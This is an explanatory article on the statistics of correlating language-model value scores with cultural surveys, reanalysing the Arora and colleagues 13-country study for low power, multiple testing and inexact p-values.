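# Correlations between language-model scores and values surveys: chance findings, corrections and small samples

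## How model scores are compared with surveys, and why many tests produce chance results

Language models learn to predict words from large amounts of text, which expresses its writers' opinions about family, religion, work and government. Researchers therefore ask whether a model also reproduces the values of the people whose language it has learned. Many of them put survey questions to the model, convert its output into numbers, and correlate those numbers with the answers of people in different countries. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) presented the first study of this kind on large language models.

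A study that compares model scores with surveys rarely tests only one correlation. Six cultural dimensions and three models give 18 correlations, and if the tests are independent, at least one will probably look significant by chance alone.

### The two surveys

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch scholar of management, built his system from questionnaires that IBM employees filled in between 1967 and 1972. His first analysis covered 116,000 participants in 40 countries and produced four cultural dimensions, and he later added two more. The current instrument, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), has 24 questions on values and six on the respondent's background. Arora and colleagues took their formulas from Hofstede's manual, which calculates each dimension from four questions. In the table, m01 stands for a country's mean answer to question 01. Each formula also has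 a constant, omitted here, which shifts every country's score by the same amount.

| Dimension | What a high score indicates | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People with little power expect and accept inequality | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their close family | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) |
| Masculinity | A preference for achievement, assertiveness and material reward | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) |
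| Uncertainty avoidance | Discomfort with ambiguous situations | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) |
| Long-term orientation | Thrift and education as preparation for the future | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) |
| Indulgence | Freedom to enjoy life and have fun | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) |

Researchers who study models usually download the country scores from the *Dimension data matrix* page of Hofstede's website instead of running the questionnaire themselves. The page includes advice to take the scores "with a grain of salt". In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, Hofstede (2013) insisted that countries can be compared only through matched samples, meaning people who are alike in every measurable respect except nationality. He wrote that a new set of samples will usually reproduce the differences between countries but should not be expected to reproduce the published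 scores.

Even the differences between countries are in doubt for the 2013 version. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, put the questions for three of the dimensions to 22,863 people in 57 countries. The country scores correlated with the published ones at only 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence. Answers to the four questions for each dimension were also inconsistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures that consistency and is customarily expected to reach at least 0.70, was 0.04, −0.71 and 0.31. Most of the respondents were students, but the same samples reproduced country differences in autonomy values that another survey had found, so Gerlach and Eriksson blame the questionnaire. If human answers to these questions barely match Hofstede's published scores, a weak match from a language model is poor evidence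 of a fault in the model.

The World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded in 1981, is much broader. It runs about every five years and uses representative samples of adults. The 2022 release of its seventh wave lists 64 countries and territories. The target sample was at least 1,200 respondents in most of them, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million people and 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, a final update in April 2024 added India and Uzbekistan. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to run to 2026.

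The World Values Survey questionnaire has more than 200 questions in 13 categories, including happiness and well-being, corruption, migration, security, religious values, and ethical values and norms. Anyone can look up how people in each country answered each question. Hofstede's system provides only six scores per country, one for each cultural dimension, so researchers can compare models with it only by dimension.

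### One question, from wording to correlation

In Question 01 of Hofstede's questionnaire, respondents picture an ideal job and rate how important it would be to "have sufficient time for your personal or home life". The scale runs from 1, of utmost importance, to 5, of very little or no importance.

Arora and colleagues worked with masked language models, an older type that fills a gap in a sentence. They rewrote the question as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___" and chose two opposite words for the gap, *important* and *unimportant*. A translation program produced versions in 13 languages, each standing for one country, such as German for Germany, Bengali for Bangladesh and Tagalog for the Philippines. The program translated the sentence with an answer word in place, which kept the grammar intact, and the researchers then blanked out that word. Native speakers of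 six of the languages checked a sample of 26 sentences. They rated how well the meaning was preserved at an average of 4.73 out of 5, though Bengali received only 4.04.

The model assigns a probability to every word that could fill the gap. The number that researchers take from the model for one survey question is the probe score, here

probe score = log P(*important*) − log P(*unimportant*).

Suppose the model gives *important* a probability of 0.06 and *unimportant* a probability of 0.002. The probe score depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities. Here the ratio is 30, so the score is the natural logarithm of 30, or about 3.4. A score of zero would mean that the two words are equally likely, and a negative score would mean that *unimportant* is more likely.

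Next, several probe scores become one category score. A category is any group of survey questions that a researcher combines into a single number, such as a Hofstede dimension or a section of the World Values Survey. Individualism combines questions 01, 04, 06 and 09, all of which concern importance. Let their probe scores in some language be 3.4, 3.9, 3.1 and 2.2. Before these go into Hofstede's formula their signs must change, because a low number means high importance in the questionnaire and low importance in the probe score. The result is

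35(−3.9 + 3.4) + 35(−2.2 + 3.1) = −17.5 + 31.5 = 14.

Without the change of sign it would be −14, and a model that ranked the countries correctly would get a correlation of −1. Arora and colleagues do not mention reversing the sign, so their individualism correlations are uncertain in sign, though not in size.

If the word for *unimportant* happens to be rare in a language, that language will have higher probe scores on all four questions, whatever its speakers value. The subtractions in the formula cancel this shift if it is the same for each question. They do not cancel it for power distance, where the formula subtracts the score on a question about agreeing and disagreeing from the score on one about how often something happens.

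For the World Values Survey, the researchers used a simpler method: they rescaled the answers to each question to a range from 0 to 1, so that a four-point question and a ten-point question count equally, and averaged them within the category for each country. Rescaling does not make a high score mean the same thing on every question. For example, one question under happiness and well-being concerns going without a cash income. A category average makes sense only if all its questions are scored in the same direction.

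Each country now has two scores, one from the model and one from the survey. Each such pair is a unit, and n is the number of units in a correlation, here 13. In other studies the unit may be a language, a topic or a category. The thousand or more interviews behind a country's survey score make that score more precise, but they do not raise n, and neither does a longer questionnaire. Arora and colleagues used three models, all long superseded. For the most recent, XLM-R, individualism scores ranged from −56.70 in Serbian to 70.19 in Bengali, and their correlation with Hofstede's country scores was 0.21.

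With chat models, the researcher can ask for a rating directly instead of having the model fill a gap. The prompt contains the question, its scale and a request for a single number, which serves as the probe score. Researchers often repeat the prompt and average the replies. Instead of using typed ratings, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, computed how likely a model was to produce each answer option and rescaled these likelihoods to sum to one, giving a distribution of answers. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, made models choose between two statements, 20 times for each pair, with the order switched in half of the trials. Better measurement of this sort can make a model's score steadier, but it does not increase the number of countries in the comparison.

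### Spearman's rho

The individualism scores of a model and the country scores of a survey have different scales, so it would be pointless to ask whether they are equal. Spearman's rank correlation, written rho, measures only whether they put the units in the same order. That suits Hofstede's scores, which he meant as relative positions. The calculation ranks the units twice, once by each score, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each unit. If no two units tie,

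rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical orders give 1 and exactly opposite orders give −1. With ties, researchers apply the ordinary (Pearson) correlation formula to the ranks instead. Five invented countries show how it works:

| Country | Survey score | Survey rank | Model score | Model rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | −0.4 | 2 | 1 |
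| B | 35 | 2 | −1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 48 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 66 | 4 | 1.9 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 80 | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This looks like strong agreement, but its value as evidence depends on how likely two rankings of five countries are to match this closely by chance.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

Under the null hypothesis, the model's order is unrelated to the survey's, and every possible order is equally likely. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Five countries have 120 possible orders. One matches the survey exactly, four differ from it by one swap of neighbours, and three differ by two separate swaps, as in the example. These eight orders have a rho of 0.8 or more. Another eight have a rho of −0.8 or less, and a two-sided test counts those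 too, because the researcher would also have noticed a strong reversal. The p-value is therefore 16/120, or 0.13.

Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. The example is not significant, and neither would a rho of 0.9 be, since its p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. With five countries, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant, with a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. Comparing the observed result with the results of reshuffled units is called a permutation test. Thirteen countries can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so software draws a random sample of the orders or uses an approximation formula. The usual approximation gives a p-value of about 0.49 for XLM-R's rho of 0.21.

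A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A large p-value does not show that there is no association, because the test may have been too weak to detect one. Power is the probability that a test detects an association of a given size when it exists. If the true correlation between a model's scores and a survey's is 0.5, which most social scientists would consider substantial, a test at the 0.05 level will detect it about 30% of the time with 10 countries and about 80% of the time with 30. A finding of "no significant correlation" in a study of 10 countries is therefore weak evidence that the scores are uncorrelated.

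### The arithmetic of many tests

A threshold of 0.05 accepts a 5% risk of a false positive, a significant result where there is no association. That is the risk for one test. Suppose a researcher runs m tests, that no association exists in any of them, and that the tests are independent. Each avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. All of them avoid it with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself m times, or 0.95^m. The chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

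1 − 0.95^m.

| Number of tests | Example | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Six Hofstede dimensions, one model | 26% | 0.3 |
| 11 | Eleven World Values Survey categories, one model | 43% | 0.55 |
| 33 | The same eleven categories, three models | 82% | 1.65 |

Real tests are rarely independent. Three models that learned from similar text tend to have similar scores, and every test in a study may use the same countries. In the extreme case, the three models have identical scores, so the 33 tests are 11 tests repeated three times. The chance of at least one false positive is then 43%, compared with 82% for independent tests. The average number of false positives stays at 1.65 because each one occurs three times. A reader who sees the same category come out significant for all three models may take it for a replication, when it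 could be one chance result repeated.

### Three corrections

Before applying a correction, a researcher chooses a family, the set of tests over which to control false positives. Two error rates are in common use. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, with the share counted as zero when there are no significant results. A researcher who reports 20 significant correlations at a false discovery rate of 5% expects about one to be wrong. At a family-wise error rate of 5%, the researcher accepts a 5% risk that one or more of the 20 are wrong.

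The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate in a single step. It divides 0.05 by the number of tests, m, and counts a result as significant if its p-value is at or below that threshold.

Sture Holm published a less severe rule for the same error rate in 1979:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
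3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Declare significant only the results before it.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg aimed at the false discovery rate in 1995:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest the threshold 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold. Declare that result significant, together with all those that have smaller p-values.

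An invented family of five tests shows the difference. Without correction four of the five results are significant.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01: significant | 0.01: significant | 0.01: significant |
| 0.012 | 0.01: no | 0.0125: significant | 0.02: significant |
| 0.021 | 0.01: no | 0.0167: no, stop | 0.03: significant |
| 0.045 | 0.01: no | no | 0.04: no |
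| 0.30 | 0.01: no | no | 0.05: no |

Bonferroni leaves one significant result, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg three. Holm starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. Benjamini-Hochberg finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values. If the third and fourth p-values were 0.033 and 0.039, Benjamini-Hochberg would count the third even though it misses its threshold of 0.03, because the fourth meets its threshold of 0.04.

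The Bonferroni correction tests each of m results at a threshold of 0.05/m. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is never greater than the sum of the tests' individual risks, so it is at most 0.05 however the tests depend on one another. Holm's rule keeps this guarantee and never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni. Its thresholds can loosen because each result correctly declared significant leaves one fewer test in which a false positive could occur. There is little reason to prefer plain Bonferroni for controlling this error rate, except that it is easy to do by hand.

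The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If a researcher accepts every p-value up to some cut-off t, then m tests without any association produce about m × t false positives. When k results pass, at most about m × t/k of them are false. Keeping that share below 0.05 means keeping t below 0.05 × k/m, which is the threshold in the rule. Benjamini and Hochberg proved the guarantee for independent tests, and later work extended it to some forms of positive dependence. If no test in the family has a real association, every significant result is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive.

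Every correction reduces a test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real correlation. With 30 countries and a true correlation of 0.5, a single test has a power of about 80%. If it is one of 33 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold to 0.0015, and the power falls below 40%.

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) shows how much a correction can remove. The paper covers how changes to a model's instructions affect its accuracy, not surveys, but the statistical problem is the same. Of its 60 tests, 11 were significant at 0.05, and two remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. If there were no real associations, three of the 60 tests would be significant on average, so some of the nine results that dropped out are probably real, but the correction cannot identify which.

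## Thirteen countries and 51 correlations, none significant

Arora and colleagues compared three language models with Hofstede's dimensions and the World Values Survey in a study first posted in 2022 and published at a workshop in 2023. None of the 51 correlations in their main results was significant. According to the abstract, the models capture differences between cultures, but these differences "only weakly align" with the surveys. With 13 countries, however, the study would have missed most correlations of moderate size.

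### Design and results

The researchers started with countries that both surveys cover and kept those with an official language spoken mainly in one country or a fairly small region. This ruled out widely shared languages such as Spanish and Arabic. Each language also needed at least 10,000 Wikipedia articles, so that the models had a reasonable amount of text to learn from. These criteria left 13 countries: Bangladesh, Germany, Greece, Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Romania, Serbia, South Korea, Turkey and Vietnam.

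Two of the models, mBERT and XLM, were trained on Wikipedia in about 100 languages, and the third, XLM-R, on 2.5 terabytes of web pages. The researchers dropped two of the World Values Survey's 13 categories, economic values and the postmaterialist index, because their questions were hard to rewrite without losing information. That left 11 categories and six Hofstede dimensions for each of the three models.

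| Dimension or category | mBERT | XLM | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hofstede** | | | |
| Indulgence | −0.44 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Individualism | −0.38 | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| Masculinity | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.22 |
| Power distance | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.11 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| **World Values Survey** | | | |
| Science and technology | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
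| Security | 0.38 | −0.22 | 0.09 |
| Social values | −0.34 | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Political culture | 0.29 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Political interest | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Migration | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Social capital | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.38 |
| Religious values | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.37 |
| Corruption | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Happiness and well-being | −0.07 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Ethical values | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 |

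The largest correlation, 0.50 for mBERT on science and technology, has a p-value of about 0.08. Thirty-three of the 51 are positive and 18 are negative. Correcting for multiple tests changes nothing here, since there are no significant results to remove. (An appendix with other versions of the scores does contain some.)

In the first of two other comparisons on the same scores, Arora and colleagues tested whether a model's scores differed between the countries in each of the 78 possible pairs. On the World Values Survey questions, between 33 and 40 pairs differed significantly, depending on the model. On Hofstede's dimensions, between zero and eight did, and chance alone would produce about four. The researchers attributed this contrast to the amount of data, because each Hofstede comparison used six dimension scores and each World Values Survey comparison used more than 200 questions. They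 based their statement that the models capture cultural differences on these tests, but the tests are weak support for it, since a rare answer word or an odd translation can also shift a language's scores.

The second comparison correlated the models with one another across the same 13 countries, again giving 51 correlations. This time 16 were significant, and the highest was 0.83, between mBERT and XLM-R on security. With the usual approximation for the p-values, five of the 16 remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and two after Bonferroni. Arora and colleagues called the models' predictions inconsistent, which is fair for religious values, where the three correlations are 0.09, −0.31 and 0.05, but less so for political interest, where they are 0.60, 0.81 and 0.75. All three models received the same translated sentences, so some of this agreement may come from the wording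 and not from anything the models learned about values. Still, the results show that 13 countries are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.8. Correlations with the surveys are harder to detect, because there is little reason to expect them to be that high.

### What 13 countries can detect

Working out which correlations a study can detect requires knowing how much its estimates vary by chance. That is awkward on the correlation scale, which stops at 1: an estimate of 0.9 has much more room to fall than to rise. The statistician Ronald Fisher's solution was to convert the correlation to another scale,

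z = ½ ln((1 + rho) / (1 − rho)),

on which the chance variation is roughly normal and has nearly the same size whatever the true correlation. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is about 1/√(n − 3). For 13 countries this is 1/√10, or 0.316.

A normally distributed estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value 95% of the time. The standard error here is 0.316, so if the true correlation is zero, the estimate will lie between −0.62 and 0.62 on the z scale in 95% of studies. A z value of 0.62 corresponds to a correlation of 0.55, and any smaller correlation, positive or negative, will not be significant. The published tables are consistent with this threshold, since Arora and colleagues marked 0.57 as significant but not 0.55 in the comparisons between models.

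*The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* argues for publishing this threshold, the smallest correlation that could be significant, with every result. The threshold is especially useful for interpreting a nonsignificant result when the researchers did not calculate power in advance.

The same method gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that will contain the true value in 95% of studies. The largest correlation in the table, 0.50 for mBERT on science and technology, has a z of ½ ln 3, or 0.549. Subtracting and adding 0.62 gives −0.07 and 1.17, which convert back to correlations of −0.07 and 0.82, so the true correlation could be zero or very strong. For mBERT on ethical values, with an estimate of 0.04, the interval runs from −0.52 to 0.58.

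Fisher derived his standard error for ordinary correlations, and rank correlations vary slightly more from sample to sample. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed multiplying the standard error by √(1 + rho²/2). That slightly widens the interval around 0.50, to between −0.11 and 0.84.

Power follows from the same quantities. If the true correlation is 0.5, estimates centre on a z of 0.549 and must reach 0.62 to be significant. The gap is 0.22 standard errors, and a normally distributed estimate lands at least that far above its centre 41% of the time. To find the number of countries for a power of 80%, a researcher calculates

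n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)²,

where z is the converted true correlation and 0.84 is the number of standard errors that leaves 80% of estimates above the threshold.

| True correlation | Power with 13 countries | Countries needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 783 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 194 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29 |
| 0.7 | 78% | 14 |

These figures are probably a little optimistic for rank correlations. *STAMP* (2026), a paper on predicting how well models handle unfamiliar data, includes a simulation of Spearman's test with 27 units. For a true correlation of 0.5, the simulated power was about 68%, compared with 77% from the formula.

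If the true correlation were 0.3, even all 64 countries and territories in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey would give a power of only about 68%, and a study that needs a separate language for each country cannot use most of them. With 13 countries, a Bonferroni correction for 51 tests would raise the threshold for significance to a correlation of about 0.8 and reduce the power to detect a true correlation of 0.5 from 41% to about 6%.

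The choice of countries matters because Arora and colleagues drew conclusions about how multilingual models learn, which should hold for other countries and languages too. The 13 countries are more or less all those that met the researchers' criteria, not a random sample, so someone interested only in them could reasonably treat 0.50 as the correlation, with no uncertainty about it.

### Why a significant result would have been misleading

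Low power also distorts significant results. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of this. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign.

Suppose the true correlation between a model and a survey is 0.2. With only 13 countries, an estimate must be at least 0.55 in absolute value to be significant, which is at least 2.7 times the true value. Significant estimates would average about 0.64 in absolute value, more than three times the true value, and about one in 20 would be negative. If all 51 true correlations were 0.2, the study would produce about five significant results on average. A reader would see strong alignment in a few categories and none in the rest, although the true alignment was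 weak and equal in all of them.

Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study of 2012 voting preferences that reported a difference of 17 percentage points (p = 0.035) between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. They considered two points a generous guess at the true difference, because opinion polls show that few voters change sides during a campaign. On that assumption, the study had a power of 6%, and a significant result had a 24% chance of having the wrong sign and would overstate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average. They found that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%. With 13 countries, power is that low for every true correlation up to about 0.55.

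Some statisticians dislike these measures. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends other tools over them, including the smallest effect that can be significant. Lakens (2025) defended the paper in a blog post, *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*. Gelman replied there that he still recommends the measures, chiefly for understanding what happens when researchers select results by significance. The dispute makes little difference here, because the minimum exaggeration of 2.7 is just the significance threshold divided by the assumed true correlation.

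Estimates from small samples are unstable even when nobody selects the significant ones. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, describe a correlation between two personality questionnaires that was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274. They then simulated 100,000 samples for each of several true correlations. They recalculated the correlation as each participant joined, from the 20th to the 1,000th, and noted the sample size after which it stayed within 0.1 of the true value. 80% of the samples had settled by 238 participants when the true correlation was 0.2, and by 143 when it was 0.5.

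Schönbrodt, writing as nicebread in *corEvol*, later reported a misplaced parenthesis in the simulation code. The paper stated that the 0.1 margin was on Fisher's z scale, but the code had measured it on the correlation scale. The published figures are correct for a margin on the correlation scale. On the z scale, the required sample size is about 260 whatever the true correlation.

No study can include 238 countries. With a margin of 0.2, the required number falls to 57 if the true correlation is 0.2 and to 34 if it is 0.5. The large surveys can include that many. Thirteen is smaller than the sample size at which the simulation starts. If the true correlation is 0.2, an estimate from 13 countries has only about a one-in-four chance of falling within 0.1 of it.

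### Do the models align, weakly or at all?

Arora and colleagues acknowledged the problem when they reported no significant correlation with Hofstede's scores, writing that "given the low sample size, this is to be expected". They did not repeat the caveat for the World Values Survey, although that comparison used the same 13 countries. Instead, they took the lack of significant correlations as showing the difference between the models' values and those in the survey. In the discussion they called the mismatch unexpected and looked for causes, such as the small and unrepresentative group of people who edit Wikipedia. These may be real problems with the training text, but the correlations do not establish that there is a mismatch.

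Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) later repeated the stronger version in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, citing the study as evidence that the values in multilingual models "do not tend to align" with surveys. They put the same questions in the same 13 languages to three sizes of another model, mT5, and reported that this confirmed that models correlate poorly with human values. However, they calculated their correlations across questions within each country. Such a correlation measures whether a model gives high scores to the statements that, say, Germans endorse most, not whether it puts Germany in the right place among the 13 countries, so a low value does not replicate the earlier result.

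To show that a model does not align with a survey, a study needs a confidence interval that excludes any correlation large enough to matter. With 13 countries, an estimate of exactly zero has an interval from −0.55 to 0.55. The more cautious phrase "weakly align" has the same problem, because an estimate of 0.2 has an interval from −0.39 to 0.68, which includes no alignment, strong alignment and a moderate reversal. The table as a whole doesn't favour weak alignment over none either. The typical size of its correlations (their root mean square) is 0.23, which is smaller than the 0.29 that 13 countries with no association would give.

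The study is therefore inconclusive. Gelman and Carlin warn that researchers often use power calculations as an "alibi" for nonsignificant results, and anyone who hoped to find alignment could misuse the figures above in this way. To prevent this, they recommend taking the assumed true effect from outside the study. For Hofstede's dimensions, a suitable source is Gerlach and Eriksson's survey, in which human answers correlated with the published scores at only 0.17 to 0.28. If a language model's answers correlated with the scores about as well, the study would have had an 8% to 15% chance of detecting the correlation.

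For individual dimensions and categories, "cannot tell" is the correct conclusion, but the 51 correlations are more informative together. If every true correlation were 0.5, about 21 of them would be significant on average, and if every one were 0.3, about eight would be. Arora and colleagues found none. It is hard to say exactly how unlikely that is, because the tests share countries and the models resemble one another. But true correlations of 0.5 or more in most categories are very hard to reconcile with the table, at least for these models and probe scores. Correlations of 0.3 in some categories and zero in others would easily fit the results. Noise in the scores could also hide a closer relationship between what the models learned and what people value.

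*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a more recent paper, words such a result better. It reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models (p = 0.77), notes that detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 units, and calls the result "inconclusive, not evidence against" the effect.

A null result can be informative if the study is large enough. *T-FIX* (2025), a benchmark for whether models explain their answers as experts would, compared the quality of explanations with the accuracy of answers over 100 examples and repeatedly found no significant correlation. A sample of that size has about 86% power to detect a true correlation of 0.3, so these results are good evidence against correlations that large. They are not good evidence against a correlation of 0.2, for which the power is only about 52%. In a comparison of countries,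 44 countries would be enough for an estimated correlation of zero to have a confidence interval within 0.3 on either side.

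## The same study's appendix: fifteen significant results among 180

Arora and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model and a survey in their main results, but they found 15 among the 180 further correlations in their appendix. For these, they changed either the probe score or the units and did not correct for the number of tests. The recalculations below use the printed correlations, which are given to two decimals, so a result very close to a threshold could fall on either side of it.

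### Where the 180 tests come from

The original probe score subtracts the log-probability of a low answer word, such as *unimportant*, from that of a high one, such as *important*. In the appendix, the researchers also scored the models with the high word alone and with the low word alone. These versions can rank languages differently, as two invented languages show:

| | Language A | Language B |
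|---|---|---|
| Probability of *important* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Probability of *unimportant* | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Score from both words | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| Score from the high word | −2.81 | −3.51 |
| Score from the low word | −6.21 | −6.91 |

The languages tie when the score uses both words, but language A scores higher when the score uses only one of them, perhaps only because fewer other words fit the gap in its sentence. The subtraction removes anything that changes both probabilities in the same proportion. Using only the high word also has an advantage, because the score is then unaffected if a language's word for *unimportant* happens to be rare. It would be hard to say in advance which version measures values best.

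Using the low word also reverses the direction of the score. A high probability for *unimportant* means the opposite of a high probability for *important*, so a correlation that indicates agreement when the high word is used indicates disagreement when the low word is used. Here too, Arora and colleagues do not mention reversing any signs.

Each word gives 18 correlations with Hofstede's dimensions and 33 with the World Values Survey categories, so the two words give 102 tests. In the other 78, the researchers examined whether a model puts a single country's dimensions in the right order, for example whether Turkey scores higher on power distance than on individualism. Thirteen countries and three models give 39 correlations over Hofstede's six dimensions and another 39 over the 11 categories. In these tests n is 6 or 11, compared with 13 in the main results.

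Rescoring makes it easy to run extra tests without noticing. A researcher with one model, one dimension and one survey now has three correlations. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 14%, but the original score is the difference of the other two, so the true figure is somewhere between 5% and 14%. A researcher who published only the best of the three would have a false-positive rate in that range while reporting 5%. Arora and colleagues instead printed every version, including the many nonsignificant results, which is the only reason a reader can compare the number of significant results with chance.

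### Fifteen results where chance predicts nine

If no association existed, an average of nine of the 180 tests (5%) would be significant by chance. For independent tests, the binomial distribution gives a probability of about 4% for 15 or more significant results, which looks like weak evidence that at least some of the associations are real.

The appendix's 15 significant results are even weaker evidence when counted with the rest of the study. The 51 correlations in the main results tested the same models against the same surveys, and none was significant. The whole study therefore has 15 significant results in 231 tests, where chance predicts 11.6. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 15 or more about 18% of the time.

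The other is dependence among the tests, which leaves the average number of false positives at nine but makes the number vary more from study to study, because false positives come in clusters. Suppose the 180 tests were really 60 tests, each repeated three times. Five false positives among the 60 would then produce fifteen significant results, and the probability of at least five is 18%, compared with 4% for at least fifteen among 180 independent tests. The real overlap is less extreme and less regular but still considerable, because the tests share models, countries and survey scores.

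Four of the 15 significant correlations are negative. If the models had learned the values in the surveys, nearly all the significant correlations should have had the sign that indicates agreement. This is hard to judge because the signs of the scores are uncertain, and a negative correlation could indicate agreement for one answer word and disagreement for the other. Even if 15 had been clearly more than expected by chance, the count would not have shown which of the correlations are real.

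### Exact p-values with six units

Some of the 15 results are significant only because of how software usually calculates p-values. The common method converts rho to a t statistic and compares it with a smooth theoretical curve. According to *Spearman correlation coefficient*, a documentation page for the widely used statistics library SciPy, this approximation is accurate only for large samples. Elsewhere, SciPy's documentation puts the requirement at more than 500 observations and suggests a permutation test for smaller samples.

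Six dimensions have 720 possible orders, few enough to count in the same way as the 120 orders of five countries. The table lists the highest values rho can take with six units and no ties.

| Rho | Orders at least this close to the survey's | Exact p-value | Usual approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.0028 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 6 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 0.89 | 12 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| 0.83 | 21 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
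| 0.77 | 37 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The approximate p-value is too low in every row. It is zero for a perfect match, which happens by chance once in 720 tries. The error matters most at a correlation of 0.83, where the approximate p-value is below 0.05 and the exact one is above it. Arora and colleagues marked two correlations of this size as significant. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* confirms that, with six units, a correlation must be at least 0.886 to be significant in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level.

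A smaller version of the same problem affects the tests with 13 countries. Without ties, the possible values of rho near the threshold are 0.549, 0.555 and 0.560. The first two round to 0.55. Under the approximation, the p-value is 0.052 for 0.549 and 0.049 for 0.555, which explains how a printed 0.55 can have an asterisk in one place and not in another. But the threshold in the York table is 0.560, so neither value is significant by that table. Three of the 15 results have a printed size of 0.55.

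Exact tests therefore remove five results and leave about ten. They also lower the number of significant results expected by chance across all 180 tests, from nine to about eight. This is because p-values with six units come in large steps. The largest one that does not exceed 0.05 is 0.033, so an exact test on six units has a false-positive rate of 3.3%. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce ten or more significant results over a quarter of the time.

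Ties slightly complicate the count. Three of the printed correlations over six dimensions have sizes of 0.84, 0.93 and 0.99, which rho cannot take unless two dimensions share a rank. Ties can easily occur because Hofstede's published scores are whole numbers, and a country can have the same score on two dimensions. Swapping two tied dimensions makes no difference, so only 360 distinct orders remain. The highest possible correlation is then 0.99, with an exact p-value of 2/360, or 0.0056. For 0.84 the exact p-value is 0.044, so this result is still barely significant.

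### The corrections, table by table

The simplest way to apply a correction is to treat each table of results as one family of tests. This is also the most favourable choice for the study, since a larger family would set stricter thresholds. The appendix has six such tables. For each, the next table gives the smallest correlation, positive or negative, that could be significant, using exact p-values and assuming no ties.

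| Analysis | Tests per table | Units | Without correction | With Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer word, Hofstede (two tables) | 18 | 13 countries | 0.56 | about 0.77 |
| One answer word, World Values Survey (two tables) | 33 | 13 countries | 0.56 | about 0.80 |
| Within each country, Hofstede | 39 | 6 dimensions | 0.89 | impossible |
| Within each country, World Values Survey | 39 | 11 categories | 0.62 | 0.86 |

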